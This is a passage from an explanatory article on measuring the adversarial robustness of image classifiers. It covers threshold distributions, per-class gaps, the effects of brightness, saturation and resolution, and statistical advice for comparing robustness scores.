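The network with the higher average has the more fragile worst image, and the ranking of the two networks reverses between the two budgets. Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the same two networks on a larger set of about 1,000 images in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*. At 0.012, "net" scored 94.8% and the other network 93.9%. At 0.04, "net" scored 40.4% and the other network 71.9%. With more images, "net" was still behind at 0.04, but its lead at 0.012 shrank from 7 points to 0.9.

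For 11 of the 12 networks, Bosman and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the thresholds follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long tail of very robust images, which pulls the average above the median. On one network, the thresholds had an average of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. If they are log-normal, half of the images have thresholds below about 0.064, and one in twenty below about 0.028.

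The evidence for a log-normal shape is limited, since a test on 100 images can miss quite large departures from it. The sample may also have been too small to support the same study's conclusion that thresholds on training and test images don't differ. The per-class study used about 1,000 images of each kind and found a difference for one of its three networks. The log-normal shape also isn't universal. Most of the MNIST networks failed the test after adversarial training, while some networks for traffic signs passed it only after adversarial training.

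The thresholds also show how much networks agree on which images are fragile. Across all pairs of the 12 networks, the average rank correlation was 0.55 on training images but only 0.39 on test images. The correlation between "net" and "relu_4_1024" was 0.13 on test images. Dong and colleagues found much stronger agreement on CIFAR-10, but they ranked training images, so their result may overstate how well networks agree on new ones. The 12 networks are also small and ordinarily trained, and with 100 images a single correlation can easily be off by 0.1 or more.

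Nobody can yet draw such curves reliably for larger networks. On CIFAR-10, the verifier answered no queries for 19% to 62% of the test images, depending on the network. For one adversarially trained traffic-sign network, the average gap between the largest proven size and the smallest known label-changing perturbation was 0.048, or about 12/255. With a gap that wide, it is unclear whether many images would pass at 8/255. The practical alternative is to draw the curve from attacks, which gives an upper bound on the score at every budget.

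Thresholds from a verifier also depend on the verifier being correct, which is hard to check when the true answer is unknown. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) address this in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* by constructing test cases whose robustness follows from how they are built.

### Curves for each class

Splitting the images by class gives a curve for each class, and the overall score is the average of these curves, weighted by the number of images in each class. In their per-class study, Bosman and colleagues measured thresholds for 100 test images of each digit on three MNIST networks. Depending on the network, 33 to 38 of the 45 pairs of digits had significantly different threshold distributions, compared with about two expected by chance.

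These differences don't show in clean accuracy. On "net", the test accuracies of the ten digits all lie between 96.8% and 99.0%, yet 33 pairs of digits differ in their thresholds. Which network was more robust also depended on the digit, so a network with the better overall curve may be the worse choice for a particular class.

They also measured the distance from pictures of the digit 9 to each of the other nine digits. A picture's ordinary minimum perturbation is the smallest of these nine distances. In most cases the distances differed significantly between target digits, so a single score may not show which mistakes are easy to cause. When some mistakes are much more harmful than others, such as reading a 130 km/h sign as a stop sign, the distance to that particular class matters more than the distance to the nearest one.

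### The same pictures with different pixel values

A score also depends on how the dataset represents its images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* varied only the brightness mapping of CIFAR-10. The researchers raised each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power $\gamma$ between 0.6 and 1.4, which is a common way to adjust exposure. They then trained and tested new networks on each version. Clean accuracy hardly changed with ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely with adversarial training.

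This may be partly because the mapping stretches or shrinks differences between colour values while the budget stays the same. In a dark part of a picture, the values 0.05 and 0.10 are about 13/255 apart. The gap grows to 22/255 with $\gamma$ = 0.6 and shrinks to 6/255 with $\gamma$ = 1.4, which is less than the usual budget of 8/255.

Another experiment had an even larger effect. The researchers increased the saturation of the images, which pushes every colour value towards 0 or 1. At level 16, for example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91. The pictures look garish but are still recognisable, and ordinary training reaches almost the same accuracy on them. After adversarial training, the results were:

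| Version of CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Fragile images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 43.2% | 4,220 |
| Saturation level 16 | 80.0% | 79.7% | 30 |

Both rows use the same photographs and labels, but nearly all of the images that were fragile no longer are. Moving colour values in the opposite direction, towards the middle of the range, lowered robust accuracy to 33.0% and left clean accuracy about the same.

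The attack was PGD with only ten steps, so a stronger attack might find more fragile images in the saturated version. But a result with proofs supports the same conclusion. When the same researchers rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white and trained a network with a method that certifies robustness, they proved that its error under attack was at most 3.00%. On the original MNIST images, the lowest bound the method could prove was 37.70%. A network can erase small perturbations of the black-and-white images by rounding the pixels again, as in Schmidt and colleagues' example with values of +1 and −1.

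They also give a theoretical example in which the classes are equally easy to tell apart but not equally easy to defend. Points fill a cube evenly in $d$ dimensions, and the class depends on whether one particular coordinate is above 1/2. With a budget of $\epsilon$, an attacker can flip only the points close to that boundary, which are a share $2\epsilon$ of the total. Now rearrange the points so that the class depends on whether the average of all coordinates is above 1/2. The best classifier still makes no errors without an attack, but its error under attack is at least

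$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2}$$

For 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, the error under attack rises from 6.3% to at least 91.7%.

For real images, the researchers looked at the distances between classes, the room available for perturbations, the size of the network and the number of training images. None of these gave a definitive explanation.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

Datasets also differ in resolution, and usually in content too. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, separated the two by shrinking the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30), and AI-generated images whose generator the network had to identify (ResynthDB). The labels and the split between training and test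 images were the same at every size. For each dataset and size, they trained a separate network with each combination of four architectures and four kinds of training or defence, 192 networks in total.

For each network, they used PGD to find the perturbation size that was enough to flip 90% of the correctly classified images. They measured size by the mean squared change per colour value. The table converts their figures for the most robust network at each size into a typical change per colour value (the square root of the mean squared change) and the $\ell_2$ length of the whole perturbation:

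| Dataset | Typical change, 64 pixels | Typical change, 400 pixels | $\ell_2$ length, 64 pixels | $\ell_2$ length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2/255 | 0.5/255 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Whether higher-resolution pictures score as more or less robust depends on how the benchmark defines its budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as resolution rises, and the change per colour value did get smaller. However, the total $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation increased, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values to change. The larger pictures would therefore look more robust with a fixed $\ell_2$ budget.

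The design controls for content but not for everything that changes with size. Networks were generally more accurate on the larger pictures, and shrinking a picture removes fine detail that networks might rely on. The most robust architecture or defence also varied with size on two of the datasets. Food-30 is the cleanest comparison because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at all four sizes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the images or the design of the networks.

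### Reporting and comparing scores

Comparing two models at a single budget isn't enough, because their curves can cross. If there is no room for the whole curve, a low quantile is more informative than the average. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose in *Robustness Margin* to report the largest budget at which, say, 95% of the correctly classified images are robust. In the example above, this budget is just under 10/255 for model A and just under 4/255 for model B, although their averages are equal. The curve should stop at budgets where perturbations often change what an image shows, which already happens to some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

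A low quantile depends on only a few images. With 100 images, its 95% confidence interval runs from the second-smallest threshold to the eleventh-smallest. Kielhöfer and colleagues needed about 200 images to tell reliably which of two MNIST networks had the larger margin, or about 100 if they assumed a log-normal distribution. That assumption is risky for adversarially trained networks. Comparing networks with more similar margins would take more images.

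Robust accuracy on the worst class is worth reporting alongside the average, because methods such as DAFA change it far more than they change the average. However, if each class has few test images, the worst class's low score is partly due to chance. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so if all 100 classes had a true robust accuracy of 45%, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 32%.

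A precise overall score also requires enough test images. At a robust accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.85 points with 10,000 images and 8.5 points with 100. Two models can be compared more precisely if they are tested on the same images, because images that both pass or both fail cancel out. If the first model passes $b$ images that the second fails, and the second passes $c$ images that the first fails, the difference is $b - c$ images, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b + c}$.

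These two counts are worth reporting because they help show whether a net gain could be due to chance. Dong and colleagues had a net gain of 12 images after removing unstable training data. If the new network had gained 12 images and lost none, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If it had gained 312 and lost 300, the standard error would be about 25 images, and chance could easily explain the gain.

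An image helps distinguish between models only if their results on it differ, which excludes most of the images that Meding and colleagues call trivial or impossible. When a verifier needs hours per image, it makes sense to focus on images whose minimum perturbations are near the perturbation budget. But researchers should choose these images using models outside the comparison, because Pestana and colleagues found that images that are robust on the models used to select them are often fragile on others.

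More images can't make up for too few training runs. If two methods vary between seeds as much as Le and Cao's networks did on the Mars images, the difference between their ten-seed averages can still have a standard error of about 5 points.

Scores on different datasets don't show which model is better. MeanSparse holds the record on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but its score is about 30 points lower on CIFAR-100 because that dataset is harder. Comparisons with ImageNet are even less informative, because the resolution and the usual perturbation budget change too. Scores can differ by more than 36 points even between two versions of one dataset, as they did with the saturated CIFAR-10 images, so a fair comparison of models requires the same images in the same format.
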